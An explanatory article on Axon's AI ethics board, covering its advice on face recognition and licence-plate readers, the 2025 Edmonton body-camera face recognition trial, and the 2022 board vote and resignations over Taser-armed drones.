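# Axon's AI Ethics Board and the 2022 resignations over Taser drones

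## What was Axon's AI Ethics Board, and what power did it have?

Axon's AI Ethics Board, in full the AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board, was a group of outside experts that advised the American company on new police technology from 2018 to 2022. Its members included law professors, computer scientists, civil-liberties advocates and police chiefs. They could recommend that Axon change or drop a product, but they could not approve or block one. According to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report by former members, the board ended when nine of its twelve members resigned in June 2022, after chief executive Rick Smith announced Taser-carrying drones for schools, a use the board had never evaluated.

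### Axon and its reasons for a board

Axon, based in Scottsdale, Arizona, was called Taser until 2017. A Taser fires barbed probes and uses electric current to make a person's muscles contract. About 94% of American police agencies issue Tasers, according to Friedman and colleagues. Axon is also the country's largest maker of police body cameras, and it sells Axon Evidence, an online platform where agencies store and manage their footage. Its revenue was $2.8 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2022, according to Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It now also sells drones and licence-plate readers. In November 2026 it disclosed a $1.2 billion investment in the drone maker Skydio, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Axon Enterprise Drops 11% After Hours Despite Record Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported.

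The board grew out of Axon's data business. According to MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*, the company's change of name was part of Smith's plan to rely less on stun guns and more on cameras, storage and data management. In February 2017, Axon bought two video-analysis companies, Dextro and Misfit, to apply AI to the footage police were collecting. In the press release that launched the board, Axon (2018) described its ultimate goal for AI as freeing officers from manual paperwork altogether. The board was to give expert guidance, with particular attention to how AI affects communities.

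People were worried about face recognition, not paperwork. Smith had told The Washington Post that Axon was not developing the technology but had it "under active consideration", according to IAPP's *Advocates urge Axon to abandon facial recognition consideration*. Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor who joined the board at the start and later chaired it, said in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* that Axon was working in a fraught area and thought an independent outside body could guide it. He and others were "a little skeptical" but agreed to listen. He had been warmer at the time of the launch, when he called such a board "desperately needed" in Route Fifty's *Artificial Intelligence for Policing Stirs Ethics Concerns* (2018), because technology so often drove policing more than any considered choice by the public did.

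### Members, money and confidentiality

The board first met on 26 April 2018, in Scottsdale, with eight members. They included a serving sheriff, the chief of Houston's transit police, the president of the Police Foundation, a computer scientist, an AI policy researcher and two privacy specialists. Most of what outsiders know about the board's workings comes from its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon chose the first members, consulting some of them in the process. After that, sitting members suggested new members and the board ratified them. The board had eleven members by June 2019, and in 2020 and early 2021 it added more academics, advocates and former police chiefs, including two members from the United Kingdom.

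The board held two full meetings a year, each usually spread over two days. Smith regularly attended with Axon's head of AI and other staff, and took part in the discussion. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each full meeting they attended, up to $15,000 a year, and covered their travel costs. Some members declined the meeting fee or gave it to charity.

Members soon worried that the meetings were not making enough progress, and Axon asked the Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law, to staff the board. The centre drafted agendas, ran discussions, did research and wrote the reports, and Axon gave it $20,000 towards these costs. Friedman directed the Policing Project and also held a seat on the board. No other member objected to the arrangement, and Axon expected it to make the board more independent. Axon no longer controlled the agenda, but the people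 drafting the board's public judgements of Axon now worked for a centre that took money from the company. The sum was small, and the board disclosed it.

Each member signed a limited non-disclosure agreement that required them to keep everything about a technology confidential while Axon was developing it. Members could discuss the technology freely once Axon made it public, but had to keep it confidential if Axon never brought it to production. They could criticise Axon's operations in general at any time, and by the board's account Axon consented whenever they wanted to tell the press something that the agreements arguably covered. Even so, a member who talked Axon out of a bad idea could not ordinarily say so, which leaves outsiders with an incomplete record of the board's influence. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues still followed the agreements and disclosed only product information that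 Axon had already made public.

Axon employees could also bring ethical concerns to the board through Mike Wagers, an Axon employee outside the AI team's chain of command, or Tracy Ann Kosa, a board member who served as its outside ombudsperson.

### The operating principles

At its first meeting, the board established six operating principles. These are promises from Axon to the board, meant to secure the information and independence that members needed. They contain no ethical doctrine about policing.

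The 2022 dispute centered on the first promise. Axon said it would give the board an opportunity to discuss the pros and cons of any new AI application or police technology it was considering that might carry "substantial ethical risks", and the most ethical way to proceed. It also promised to bring any product that raised ethical concerns to the board for discussion before launch, so that members could offer guidance on its development.

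This is a fairly loose duty to consult. The principle sets no minimum review period and does not oblige Axon to wait for a recommendation, follow it or give reasons for rejecting it. It also does not define a launch, so the second part alone leaves unclear whether publicly announcing something years away from sale counts as one. The first part is harder to avoid because it applies as soon as Axon is considering a technology. Friedman later said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that the principles required Smith to consult the board before announcing the drone plan publicly.

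The other five principles concern disclosure:

- Axon would build tools for overseeing how police used its AI and related technologies, and tell the board which tools it had put in place.
- It would explain the logic of its algorithms, what it intended them to do, how people might misuse them and what it was doing to prevent that.
- It would describe the data on which it trained each model, the possible biases in that data and the steps it had taken against them.
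- It would list every input that an algorithm used when running.
- It would set out its measures for data security and privacy.

In 2019 the board judged Axon "fastidious" in keeping these promises, almost to a fault. Axon staff spent so much of the early meetings presenting that members had little time to deliberate, and members once learned of a product shortly before the meeting where they were to discuss it. The board saw no ill intent. Axon responded by sending briefings and short videos ahead of time and timing meetings to its development schedule.

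### Advice without a veto

The board said its purpose was to guide and advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products". Fortune (2022) noted that management could ignore the board. Jeremy Gillula, one of the original members, told MuckRock that as far as he knew the board could not force anyone at Axon to do anything, and that its power was "the ability to speak". The members who resigned in 2022 wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* that serving on the board had let them inform the public and policymakers, speak out about harms and propose practical solutions.

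Much of the board's effect depended on timing. Members wanted to see a product before Axon began designing it, when changes were easy and the company might still drop the idea. Their non-disclosure agreements were also most restrictive at that stage, so they could only try to persuade Axon privately.

Axon sometimes followed the board's advice. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* describes a feature that let the public capture social media posts and web pages and send them to the police through Axon Citizen, the company's service for collecting evidence from the community. Board members worried about privacy, faked videos and over-policing, and Axon disconnected the feature from Axon Citizen. The resigning members said in 2022 that Axon had rejected the board's advice on other occasions. The board could not appeal those decisions.

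### How the board evaluated a product

The board assessed uses of a technology, and seldom the technology as a whole. Its evaluation framework has four steps:

1. Describe the use case, meaning one specific use of the technology, without settling the details of the design.
2. Assess the potential benefits, including unintended ones.
3. Assess the potential costs, again including unintended ones.
4. Consider design features that would increase the benefits and reduce the costs.

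To assess a product's benefits, the board asked what problem the product would solve, how serious that problem was and how certain it was that the technology would help. It wanted the answer to name a public safety goal, not just "law enforcement needs". To assess possible harms, it asked about misuse, privacy, racial bias, legal rights, whether more people would be stopped or arrested, and how the rest of the industry would respond to Axon's example. The board thought reasonable people could weigh the same facts differently, and it did not expect these questions to produce a calculation. It expected to revisit earlier steps as a design took shape.

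Board members and Axon staff worked through a hypothetical traffic stop in which the driver has forgotten her licence. The officer would confirm her identity with face matching, which compares a person's face with a database. The board's remarks on the case are scattered through the first report, but they can be put in the framework's order.

Police would not have to take someone to the station just to check a name, which the board thought could be a great benefit. But nobody knew how often this happened. The board's police members asked around and heard that it might be fairly common, but the board wanted stronger evidence. It also wanted to know how officers already dealt with the problem. The evaluation of a use case could end at this step if no meaningful benefit emerged.

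The board doubted that the driver's consent would be a sufficient safeguard. People often feel unable to refuse a police officer, and the board cited statistics showing that Black and Hispanic drivers were more likely to undergo "consent" searches, even though those searches turned up contraband less often. Any face recognition on a body camera carried other risks. The software might name the wrong person, and an agency that had bought it to identify drivers might start using it for something else, such as looking for people on a wanted list. Using mugshots as the database would keep the pool of faces small but reproduce past inequities in arrests, while using driving-licence photographs would spread the burden more evenly but make the tool far more powerful.

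Design choices might have reduced some of these drawbacks. Body-camera batteries could not last through a shift of continuous scanning, so an officer would probably have to start each scan, and Axon could require the officer to state a reason or get a supervisor's approval first. The camera could make a single comparison and keep no image. Axon could also fix the permitted uses at the time of sale, which the board strongly preferred to letting police customise the system. The board did not decide for or against using face recognition in the traffic stop, but its general conclusion in 2019 was that the technology was not yet reliable enough for its use on body cameras to be ethically justified.

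### The open letter and the board's reply

On the day of the board's first meeting, 42 civil-rights, civil-liberties and technology groups sent it an open letter. The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Gillula worked for EFF but sat on the board in a personal capacity, and EFF said he had taken no part in the letter.

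The groups made four demands. They wanted the board to declare some products categorically unethical, especially real-time face recognition on body cameras. They believed this technology would discourage protest, misidentify innocent people and prime officers to use more force than a situation required, and that no policy or safeguard could make it acceptable. They wanted the board to put the people most affected by policing at the centre of its deliberations, including survivors of mass incarceration and police violence. They wrote that an ethics process that didn't include heavily policed communities would have "no legitimacy". They asked Axon to use every available means to prevent its customers from using its products unethically, such as contracts allowing it to withdraw a product from an agency that abused it. Finally, they wanted ethical review of all Axon's digital products, including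 the evidence platform it already sold.

Axon had invited people from the civil-liberties and racial-justice community to join, but most declined, partly because of the non-disclosure agreements. The open letter raised further doubts about who sat on the board.

The board printed the letter in full in its 2019 report and answered parts of it. It disagreed "with respect" about confidentiality, saying that the agreements had made Axon's staff candid and had not stopped members from speaking publicly about the company. It largely accepted the criticism of its membership. It described itself as less diverse than it should be, counted "at least one member from affected communities", and regretted the absence of those who had turned Axon down. The board said members had joined because Axon promised them independence and access to information, and because Axon's size gave them a chance to influence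 police technology more widely.

The part-time board could not meet the demand to review everything Axon sold, so it concentrated on AI products in development and heard only a short briefing on new models of the Taser and the body camera. Its position on misuse by customers was much closer to the letter's. Axon at first said it could neither dictate how police used its products nor patrol misuse. The board repeatedly objected that Axon already controlled some aspects of use, and urged it to build products that were hard to abuse and easy to audit. The board and the groups disagreed on principle about face recognition. The groups wanted a permanent refusal, while the board left open whether any use on body cameras could ever be justified.

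### The community as customer

The board was also "emphatic" that Axon's real customer was the community police agencies serve, although the agencies buy the company's products and Axon markets to them. It said design and marketing should reflect this. The same idea underlies the framework's requirement of a public safety goal.

In response, according to the Policing Project, Axon hired Regina Holloway from that organization as its first vice president of community impact. Holloway, a former defence attorney and police-oversight investigator, led a new Community Coalition that was to work with product teams. Axon also built the board's framework into its product development process. These steps brought community concerns into the company, but police agencies were still the buyers, so communities that disliked a product had no contract they could cancel.

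## What did the board advise on face recognition and licence-plate readers, and did Axon follow it?

In 2019 the board advised Axon not to develop face matching and to limit what police could do with its planned licence-plate readers. Axon kept face matching off its body cameras until December 2025, when it began a trial with police in Edmonton, Canada. It went ahead with the plate readers after offering to build several of the safeguards the board wanted.

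### The face recognition report

People use "face recognition" for several techniques, and the Axon AI Ethics Board objected to only one of them, face matching. Its June 2019 report distinguished matching from two other techniques, as Axon did. Face detection establishes only that a picture contains a face, and face re-identification picks out the same face again later in a video. Axon was developing both for software that blurs faces before police release footage. The board strongly supported this because the cost of blurring can keep footage from the public, but it noted that Axon could later adapt what it learned to other uses.

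The board came to six conclusions about face recognition:

1. The technology was too unreliable to justify on body cameras. Before anyone deployed it, it should at least become far more accurate and work equally well across races, genders and other groups.
2. People should discuss its false positive and false negative rates, not its "accuracy".
3. Companies should not sell police a tool that they can customise completely.
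4. No jurisdiction should adopt it without an open, democratic process.
5. Development should start from evidence of a real benefit.
6. Any assessment should reflect how policing actually works and what the equipment can do.

The board cared as much about equal performance across groups as about overall reliability. The software at the time made more errors of both kinds on people of colour, women and young people. Policing already treated groups unequally, and the board called adding to those disparities "a complete non-starter". It urged Axon to work with independent researchers on more representative training data. The board promised only that it would reconsider the technology if it met both conditions.

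### Why the board rejected "accuracy"

Vendors often described their software as 99% accurate. The board thought such figures meant nothing without the test conditions, including the lighting, the distance and angle of the face, and whether the camera was moving. Most of these conditions are poor in body-camera footage. A single figure also doesn't separate false positives, where the software matches the wrong person, from false negatives, where it fails to match the right one.

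Suppose, using invented numbers, that police cameras scan 100,000 faces, 20 of which belong to wanted people. If the software wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else and misses 10% of the wanted people, it finds 18 of the 20 but also raises about 100 false alarms. The table compares this with a stricter setting and with software that never matches anyone.

| Setting | Wanted people found | False alarms | Alerts that are right | "Accuracy" |
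|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18 of 20 | about 100 | 15% | 99.9% |
| Stricter (0.01% false positives, 40% missed) | 12 of 20 | about 10 | 55% | 99.98% |
| Never matches anyone | 0 of 20 | 0 | none to count | 99.98% |

Useless software scores as well as the best of the other programs because almost nobody in the crowd is wanted. The stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses more wanted people, and the board said the right balance depended on the use case. It could imagine accepting more false alarms in a search for a missing person with dementia. With a most-wanted list, a false alarm could lead an officer to approach an innocent person while expecting trouble.

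### Who should decide how police use it

The board wanted companies to fix the permitted uses at the time of sale and to prevent anyone from altering a camera to run a less accurate algorithm.

The board wanted fixed uses so that, for example, police could not start a most-wanted list with a few violent offenders and then add everyone with an open warrant. Most warrants are for minor offences, and New Jersey's Supreme Court had recently dismissed almost 790,000 of these, for offences such as parking violations. The burden of warrants was also uneven. In Ferguson, Missouri, 92% of the municipal court's arrest warrants in 2013 were in cases against African Americans.

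Police officials often made these choices with little public input. The board wanted an open process that involved institutions other than the police, though it did not insist on a public vote. It called for legislation because it thought courts were too slow to be the only safeguard and warrants could not control mass scanning.

### What Axon promised in 2019

The board asked Axon to commit not to develop any face matching products, either for body cameras or for Axon Evidence. Axon promised only that it "will not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", according to a statement by Smith that AFP quoted in *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). Smith presented this as consistent with the board's recommendation, but he also cited "technological limitations" and said that face matching "deserves further research".

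Axon could therefore keep developing the technology, use it in other products, or change its mind later. The Policing Project still wrote in *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* that Axon had agreed to the board's request.

The board probably did not change Smith's mind. In April 2018 he had called the benefits of face recognition too promising to ignore, IAPP reported. By August, when the board had met only once, he was telling investors that the technology was not accurate enough for body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. Axon also told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product, and body-camera batteries could not support continuous scanning.

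Face recognition was also meeting political opposition. San Francisco banned city use of face surveillance in May 2019, and EFF was backing a California bill to keep the technology off police body cameras.

Some evidence suggests that the board did influence Axon's decision. Smith was still talking about an "opportunity" in May 2019, according to Quartz's *Axon, the maker of police body cams, won't pursue facial recognition*. The board also believed that its deliberations had changed which products Axon developed, though it did not say which ones. Most likely, the board reinforced a decision that Axon was already inclined to make. Its more distinctive contribution was to get a public promise from Axon and set conditions for outsiders to judge any return to face recognition by.

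### The Edmonton trial

Axon returned to face recognition on 3 December 2025, when up to 50 Edmonton officers began wearing Axon cameras equipped with it for a trial lasting the rest of the month, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The software ran whenever a camera was recording, but officers received no alerts. Specially trained colleagues checked the possible matches later. Police said they would delete the still images after the trial and keep the original video under their usual rules.

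The Associated Press reported that police used the cameras to look for people on two lists. One had 6,341 people whom police had flagged with cautions such as "violent or assaultive" or "escape risk". The other had 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant. Police ran the trial only in daylight. They hoped a later version would warn officers about a dangerous person nearby so they could call for help.

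These lists are long enough to change the arithmetic above. If everyone listed lived in Edmonton, which has just over a million people, up to 7 in every 1,000 residents would be on a list, compared with 1 in 5,000 in the illustration. At the ordinary setting's error rates, correct alerts would outnumber false ones by about six to one. But most of the correct alerts would be about someone with a caution on file, not someone police were trying to arrest. A longer list also gives the software more people that it could confuse with each passer-by.

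Withholding alerts kept officers from acting on a false match during the trial. It also meant the trial could not show how officers behave when a camera warns them about someone, which was one of the board's main worries.

Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, defended the trial as "early-stage field research" and "not a launch". He argued that the technology had become much more accurate, that oversight was clearer and that police elsewhere were already using it. Axon would tune the software to avoid naming the wrong person, even if it missed some people on the list. A human would review every match, and the system would immediately discard faces that didn't resemble anyone on the list. Much of this is close to what the board had recommended, but each police agency would choose its own list. Smith did not mention the board when he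 explained why Axon had stopped in 2019.

Axon also hasn't shown that the technology meets the board's condition of equal performance. The company told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman, the board's former chair, wanted Axon to publish its evaluations. He said "a pilot is a great idea", but that this one lacked transparency and accountability, and that neither police nor vendors should make the decision alone. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, said it could also add face recognition to body cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively.

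The Edmonton Police Commission reviewed the trial in September 2025 and had no objections because it was only a proof of concept, the commission's chair said in Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. But police announced the trial only the day before it began, and sent a privacy assessment to Diane McLeod, Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, the same day.

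McLeod objected that they had started before she could review it. "There is no exception in the act for pilots," she said, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. Police replied that the regulations required them to submit an assessment, not to wait for her response. Whichever reading is right, a review that finishes after the trial cannot protect people the cameras have already scanned.

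Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, objected to putting face recognition on body cameras at all, arguing that Edmonton was using the cameras to watch the public, which had accepted them as a way to watch the police. Privacy International had made a similar argument in *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras*. Improving the software would not resolve this objection and may even strengthen it, since a more accurate camera is also a more powerful surveillance tool.

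Axon had declined to name the company that supplied the face recognition. In April 2026, CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026) identified it as Corsight AI, an Israeli firm, using documents CBC had obtained. The documents also mentioned a "critical fault" outage and a possible extension of the trial. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) noted that some language in the records could allow police to share sensitive data, and that McLeod was still reviewing the project. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the project probably the highest-risk algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada, in *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026). Neither Axon nor the police appear to have published accuracy results or announced a decision on further testing.

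Axon has not announced face matching for its newest camera, the Body 5, either. The press release of 24 October 2026 does not mention it. The camera has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and 20% more battery life than the last one. Axon says it has room for future AI features, so hardware is becoming less of a reason to leave face matching out.

### Licence-plate readers

Axon told the board about its plans for a plate reader in May or June 2019, while it was still developing the product. The operating principles provided for this kind of early consultation. Members discussed the reader over the summer and again in September. On 23 October, Axon announced it and the board published its advice in the *Second Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019).

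A plate reader photographs passing vehicles, reads their plates and usually stores the time and place. Most also check each plate against a "hot list" of vehicles that police want to find. They typically keep records of plates that aren't on the list too, which builds up a history of where innocent people have driven. The largest plate-reader company claimed 9 billion scans from private companies, and a reporter used one such database to follow a man's car over several years. The board questioned why police should record anything about drivers they had no reason to suspect.

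Axon's product could make this much more common. Early readers cost nearly $25,000 per vehicle, so most agencies could equip only a few cars. Axon planned to build its reader into dashboard cameras that could scan three lanes of traffic, potentially in every car an agency owned.

The board found some evidence that licence-plate readers help police recover stolen cars, but little that they reduce crime overall. It cited an American Civil Liberties Union analysis of more than 29 million plate reads in Maryland in the first half of 2012. Only 0.2% matched a hot list, and 97% of those matches were for registration or emissions violations. The remaining matches, including those for serious crimes, made up about 6 in every 100,000 reads.

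Licence-plate readers mounted on patrol cars place a heavier burden on poor and minority neighbourhoods, because officers patrol those areas disproportionately. In Oakland, California, EFF had found more scanning in areas with more Black and Latino residents. Police could also use the readers to collect unpaid fines, which would hit low-income drivers hardest.

The board made 15 recommendations on licence-plate readers. As with face recognition, it wanted communities to have a real chance to object before police acquired the technology, and agencies to publish their rules for using it. It said hot lists should generally leave out minor offences and unpaid fines, and agencies should be able to turn off immigration alerts. It also said Axon should set the shortest workable storage period as the default and keep an audit trail of searches. The board did not specify a period because nobody knew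 how often police used old records, though some jurisdictions managed with 30 days or less.

The board also said that police should never stop a car based only on an alert. The camera might misread the plate, the hot list might be out of date, or someone other than the owner might be driving. Officers had already held innocent people at gunpoint after mistaken alerts. The board wanted officers to check the plate themselves and, if they were looking for the owner, check that the driver fitted the description.

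Axon could not solve all these problems through design, because police could buy from a less careful competitor. The board feared a "race-to-the-bottom" and called for local and federal laws. EFF said that a body set up by a police technology company was now making the same criticisms that EFF and other advocates had made for years.

Still, the board did not tell Axon to stay out of the market, though it declined to endorse the company's entry. It thought falling prices made wider use "seemingly inescapable" and hoped a better-designed product would raise standards. That reasoning could justify selling almost anything that competitors already sell. Smith made a similar argument for face recognition in 2025, when he wrote that the technology was "already here".

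Axon told the board that it could let agencies choose which offences triggered an alert, track whether scans were concentrated in certain neighbourhoods, and provide training on the default settings. It said it could also build a public website for each agency, showing its policies, storage periods and hit rates. Axon made these offers before the product was finished, so they don't show what it shipped or which settings it turned on by default. The board reviewed the resulting camera system, Fleet 3, in 2020, according to the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. Axon launched another plate reader, Lightpost, in December 2025, its product manager said in Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore* (2026).

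The 2020 review also covered the social media tool that Axon disconnected from Axon Citizen after board members objected. The board's influence is easier to see here than with face matching, because Axon changed its plans for a specific feature.

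## Why did the board vote against even a limited trial of Taser drones?

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a trial of Taser-carrying drones, even with all the safeguards the board had designed. The majority thought the drones might save lives but did not trust American police departments to make the safeguards work.

Most of what outsiders know about the vote comes from the January 2023 report by Friedman and colleagues. The nine members who resigned wrote it with two Policing Project lawyers, and the three who stayed are not among its authors. At least one of the nine, the Chicago community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the trial, according to The Record, but the report spends several pages on the majority's reasons and one paragraph on the minority's. Axon acknowledged at the time that most of the board had advised against proceeding, Government Fleet reported.

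### Project ION

In 2021 Axon told the board it planned to develop ION, a Taser module that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. A subcommittee did research, consulted Axon's staff and drafted recommendations, and the full board considered the idea for more than a year.

In 2016, after hours of negotiation with a man suspected of shooting five officers dead, Dallas police killed him with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot. ION would use a much less dangerous weapon, but it would turn this improvised tactic into a product any department might buy. Friedman told The Record that the board had to ask whether this was a line "we just don't wanna cross".

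Several members thought some uses, such as controlling protests or patrolling the border, deserved no further consideration. The board decided to study only the use case it found most persuasive, in which officers face someone too dangerous to approach. Axon's Taser 7 had a maximum range of 25 feet, and officers usually had to be closer to hit their target reliably. The average person can sprint 21 feet in about 1.5 seconds, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun, which works from farther away. A drone could carry the Taser within range while the officers kept their distance. Police members of the board described shootings in their own departments in which such a device might have saved someone's life.

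### The safest trial the board could design

The board first designed the safest trial it could, then voted on whether Axon should run it. Members voted on the assumption that Axon would adopt the whole design, so they did not have to guess which safeguards the company would keep.

Axon had already proposed some principles. Humans would be accountable for every decision to use force, operators would de-escalate when possible and use only non-deadly force, and someone would review each incident. The board turned these into a much longer list. Its main safeguards were:

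- ION would never carry a lethal weapon or fire autonomously. A person would have to decide on each shot, so an operator could not tell the drone to fire at anyone holding a gun.
- A lock-out would prevent the Taser from firing until a supervisor confirmed that the shot complied with the law and the department's policy.
- Police would need authorisation from a legislature, as well as a policy that banned every use it did not expressly permit. One member thought the policy would be enough.
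- An officer would have to be on the scene, with a view of both the drone and the suspect unless that was too dangerous.
- Police would investigate each use and publish a report. Axon would also build a public website with video of each incident, and would not sell ION anywhere that prohibited such disclosure.
- Axon would vet its customers and disable the product for any that abused it. It might do this by selling ION as a service that it could switch off.

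The board also wanted protection against hacking and misfires, special training for operators, and an independent audit of any AI that helped aim the weapon. It did not decide how accurate ION had to be.

It also didn't settle when police could fire. The US Constitution requires police to use only "reasonable" force, which depends partly on whether the suspect threatens officers or anyone else. An operator at a safe distance can't claim to have feared for their own life, so a shot that would be reasonable for an officer nearby might not be for the operator. The board agreed that ION might need stricter rules than an ordinary Taser. It also said officers should try to de-escalate first unless the suspect posed an imminent threat to others.

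Some safeguards would also have made ION less useful. A supervisor could hardly approve a shot in the 1.5 seconds it takes someone to run 21 feet, so the device would have suited standoffs better than sudden attacks. Friedman and colleagues did not estimate how many police shootings develop slowly enough for a supervisor to approve its use.

### Do Tasers reduce the use of force?

Some members wanted to know whether police with Tasers use force more often, since an officer might use a Taser instead of talking as well as instead of a gun. Axon agreed to pay for a literature review by the economists Jennifer Doleac and Maya Mikdash, who found only three studies that tried to measure the causal effect of Tasers on police use of force, with mixed results. Friedman and colleagues cite a version from December 2022, seven months after the vote, so it is unclear how much of this evidence members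 had when they voted.

The first study used a policy change in Chicago. Until March 2010, the police department issued Tasers only to sergeants and field training officers. It then gave about 400 to patrol officers. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) compared the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among the sergeants and field training officers, who already had Tasers. It estimated that Tasers initially increased patrol officers' total use of force by just over 10%, though the result was only marginally significant. Officers used Tasers much more and other kinds of force only slightly less.

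In late 2012, the department bought a new Taser model and retrained its officers, with more material on health risks and legal liability. Ba and Grogger estimated that Tasers reduced total use of force by 14% after these changes. Patrol officers still used force about as often as they had before 2010, but the comparison group's rate had risen, and the method assumes that patrol officers' rate would have risen just as much without Tasers. Ba and Grogger couldn't separate the effect of the retraining from that of the new model.

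The most important result for ION was that Ba and Grogger found no significant change in the use of firearms. This does not show that Tasers had no effect, because officers used guns in only 733 of the 36,112 incidents in the data, too few for a precise estimate. The estimated effect after the retraining was a fall of roughly a third, which could easily have been due to chance.

An experiment in Las Vegas gave a more encouraging result. Researchers put 64 officers, half of them carrying Tasers, through training scenarios. Faced with a potentially lethal threat, 17 of the 32 officers without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of the 32 with Tasers. But the officers knew they were in no danger and might have acted differently if their lives had been at risk.

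The British study took place in the City of London, the capital's financial district. In *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, Ariel, Lawes and colleagues found that police used force 23% more often on shifts that included an officer with a Taser. The increase was 48% for the officers carrying Tasers and 19% for their colleagues. Yet officers fired the weapons only twice in a year, according to the University of Cambridge. The researchers thought the sight of a Taser might make suspects more aggressive and so lead officers to use more force.

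The researchers randomly chose 400 shifts to include a Taser and compared them with 400 that did not, but they did not randomly choose which officers carried one. Doleac and Mikdash pointed out that more aggressive officers might have signed up for Taser training first. That could explain much of the 48% increase. It less obviously explains the increase among colleagues without Tasers, though an aggressive officer can draw others into a struggle. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, also objected that the City of London's force of fewer than 700 officers is small and unusual, according to PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*.

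None of these studies tested a drone, and only the Las Vegas scenario closely resembled the situation the board was considering one for. The evidence did not show whether ION would replace gunfire or whether it would add force elsewhere.

The benefit was also likely to vary by country. American police had shot and killed over 1,000 people in the past year. In the most recent year of data, police killed 11 people in Germany and 3 in England and Wales, where most officers don't carry guns. The trial's design would have allowed Axon to run it in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, but some members wanted to decide separately about the United States and other countries.

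### The vote

Friedman, who chaired the meeting, told The Record it was "easily our most fraught ever." Members took turns giving their views, argued and then voted. They all thought the potential benefit was serious and the decision was difficult.

The four who supported the trial thought police killings were an urgent problem that had proved very hard to solve. They believed the safeguards reduced the risks enough to justify testing ION in a few cities. Some were particularly reassured that a legislature would have to authorise it, so communities could refuse through their elected representatives.

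The other eight accepted that Axon was willing to adopt safeguards, but police departments would have to enforce many of them, and departments often failed to enforce the rules they already had. Many had policies on Tasers, yet officers had still used them on young children and people in handcuffs.

The majority did not think the courts would make up for this. A legal doctrine called qualified immunity protects officers from civil suits unless they have violated clearly established law. Even when an officer loses a case, the employer almost always pays.

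The United States also has about 18,000 police agencies that vary widely in size and quality. Axon could vet an agency before selling it ION but would have little control over who the agency hired later. In any given year, an average of just under 1,100 officers working in Florida had previously been fired by a police agency.

Some concerns were specific to remote weapons. Research on military drones suggested that operators might see people as figures on a screen and feel less responsible for hurting them. Friedman said the controls felt "a little bit too much like a gaming platform". Members also worried that officers would get used to working from a distance even when they could negotiate better in person, and that armed drones would turn the public against useful unarmed ones. Some thought expensive weapons could divert money from alternatives to the police, such as sending other responders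 to people in a mental health crisis.

The majority's concern that agencies vary in quality is a stronger argument against selling ION widely than against a small trial. Axon could have chosen a few well-run departments without committing to sell the product to anyone else. However, the board had designed the trial for an ideal agency, so good results could have shown that the weapon worked and sometimes replaced a gun, but not what a badly run department would do with it. The trial therefore could not have settled the main disagreement between the two sides.

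### Would the same argument rule out handheld Tasers?

Taken literally, the majority's argument would also rule out handheld Tasers, because the same departments use them under the same laws, with the same weak enforcement and rehired officers. Max Isaacs, a Policing Project lawyer who helped the board with its assessment, told The Record that nobody had found a way to prevent existing abuses of Tasers, and that putting one on a drone "only magnified" the concern.

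The majority could reply that drones carry extra risks, such as hacking and the operator's emotional distance. It could also argue that taking away a weapon officers already have is different from giving them a new one, because officers without Tasers might use their guns instead. Some later evidence supports that last point. UC Merced's *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (2024), by Courtenay Monroe, Sophia Hatz and Kristine Eck, found that tighter appeals court restrictions on Taser use in the US were associated with more fatal police shootings.

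That finding also weakens the majority's case, because if Tasers prevent deaths even in flawed departments, the flaws alone are not enough reason to reject a remote version. The board would have had to weigh the shootings ION might prevent against the harm it might add, and neither side appears to have tried to do this in numbers. The harm from handheld Tasers can be serious. Amnesty International counted at least 500 deaths after Taser-type shocks in the United States between 2001 and 2012, and 90% of the people in one study of such deaths were unarmed.

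The majority's argument is easier to defend if it is narrowed to the claim that anyone who wants to give police a new weapon should first show that its benefits outweigh the likely misuse. ION had not met that standard in 2022, although a trial could have provided some of the evidence. Handheld Tasers might not have met it when they were new either, so people who believe those weapons have saved many lives have reason to think the standard is too strict.

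### Higher standards or a race to the bottom

The board also considered how ION would affect other companies. If Axon entered the market first, its size might let it set high standards for the industry, because lawmakers and the public would come to expect its safeguards. But its entry might encourage competitors to sell armed drones with fewer controls, and Axon might then weaken its own controls to keep up. Members also worried that ION would make armed police drones seem normal and hasten the move to lethal ones, and that governments with poor human rights records would copy it.

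The case for restraint was stronger for Taser drones than for licence-plate readers, because police could already buy the readers elsewhere, while Axon might have been creating the market for the drones.

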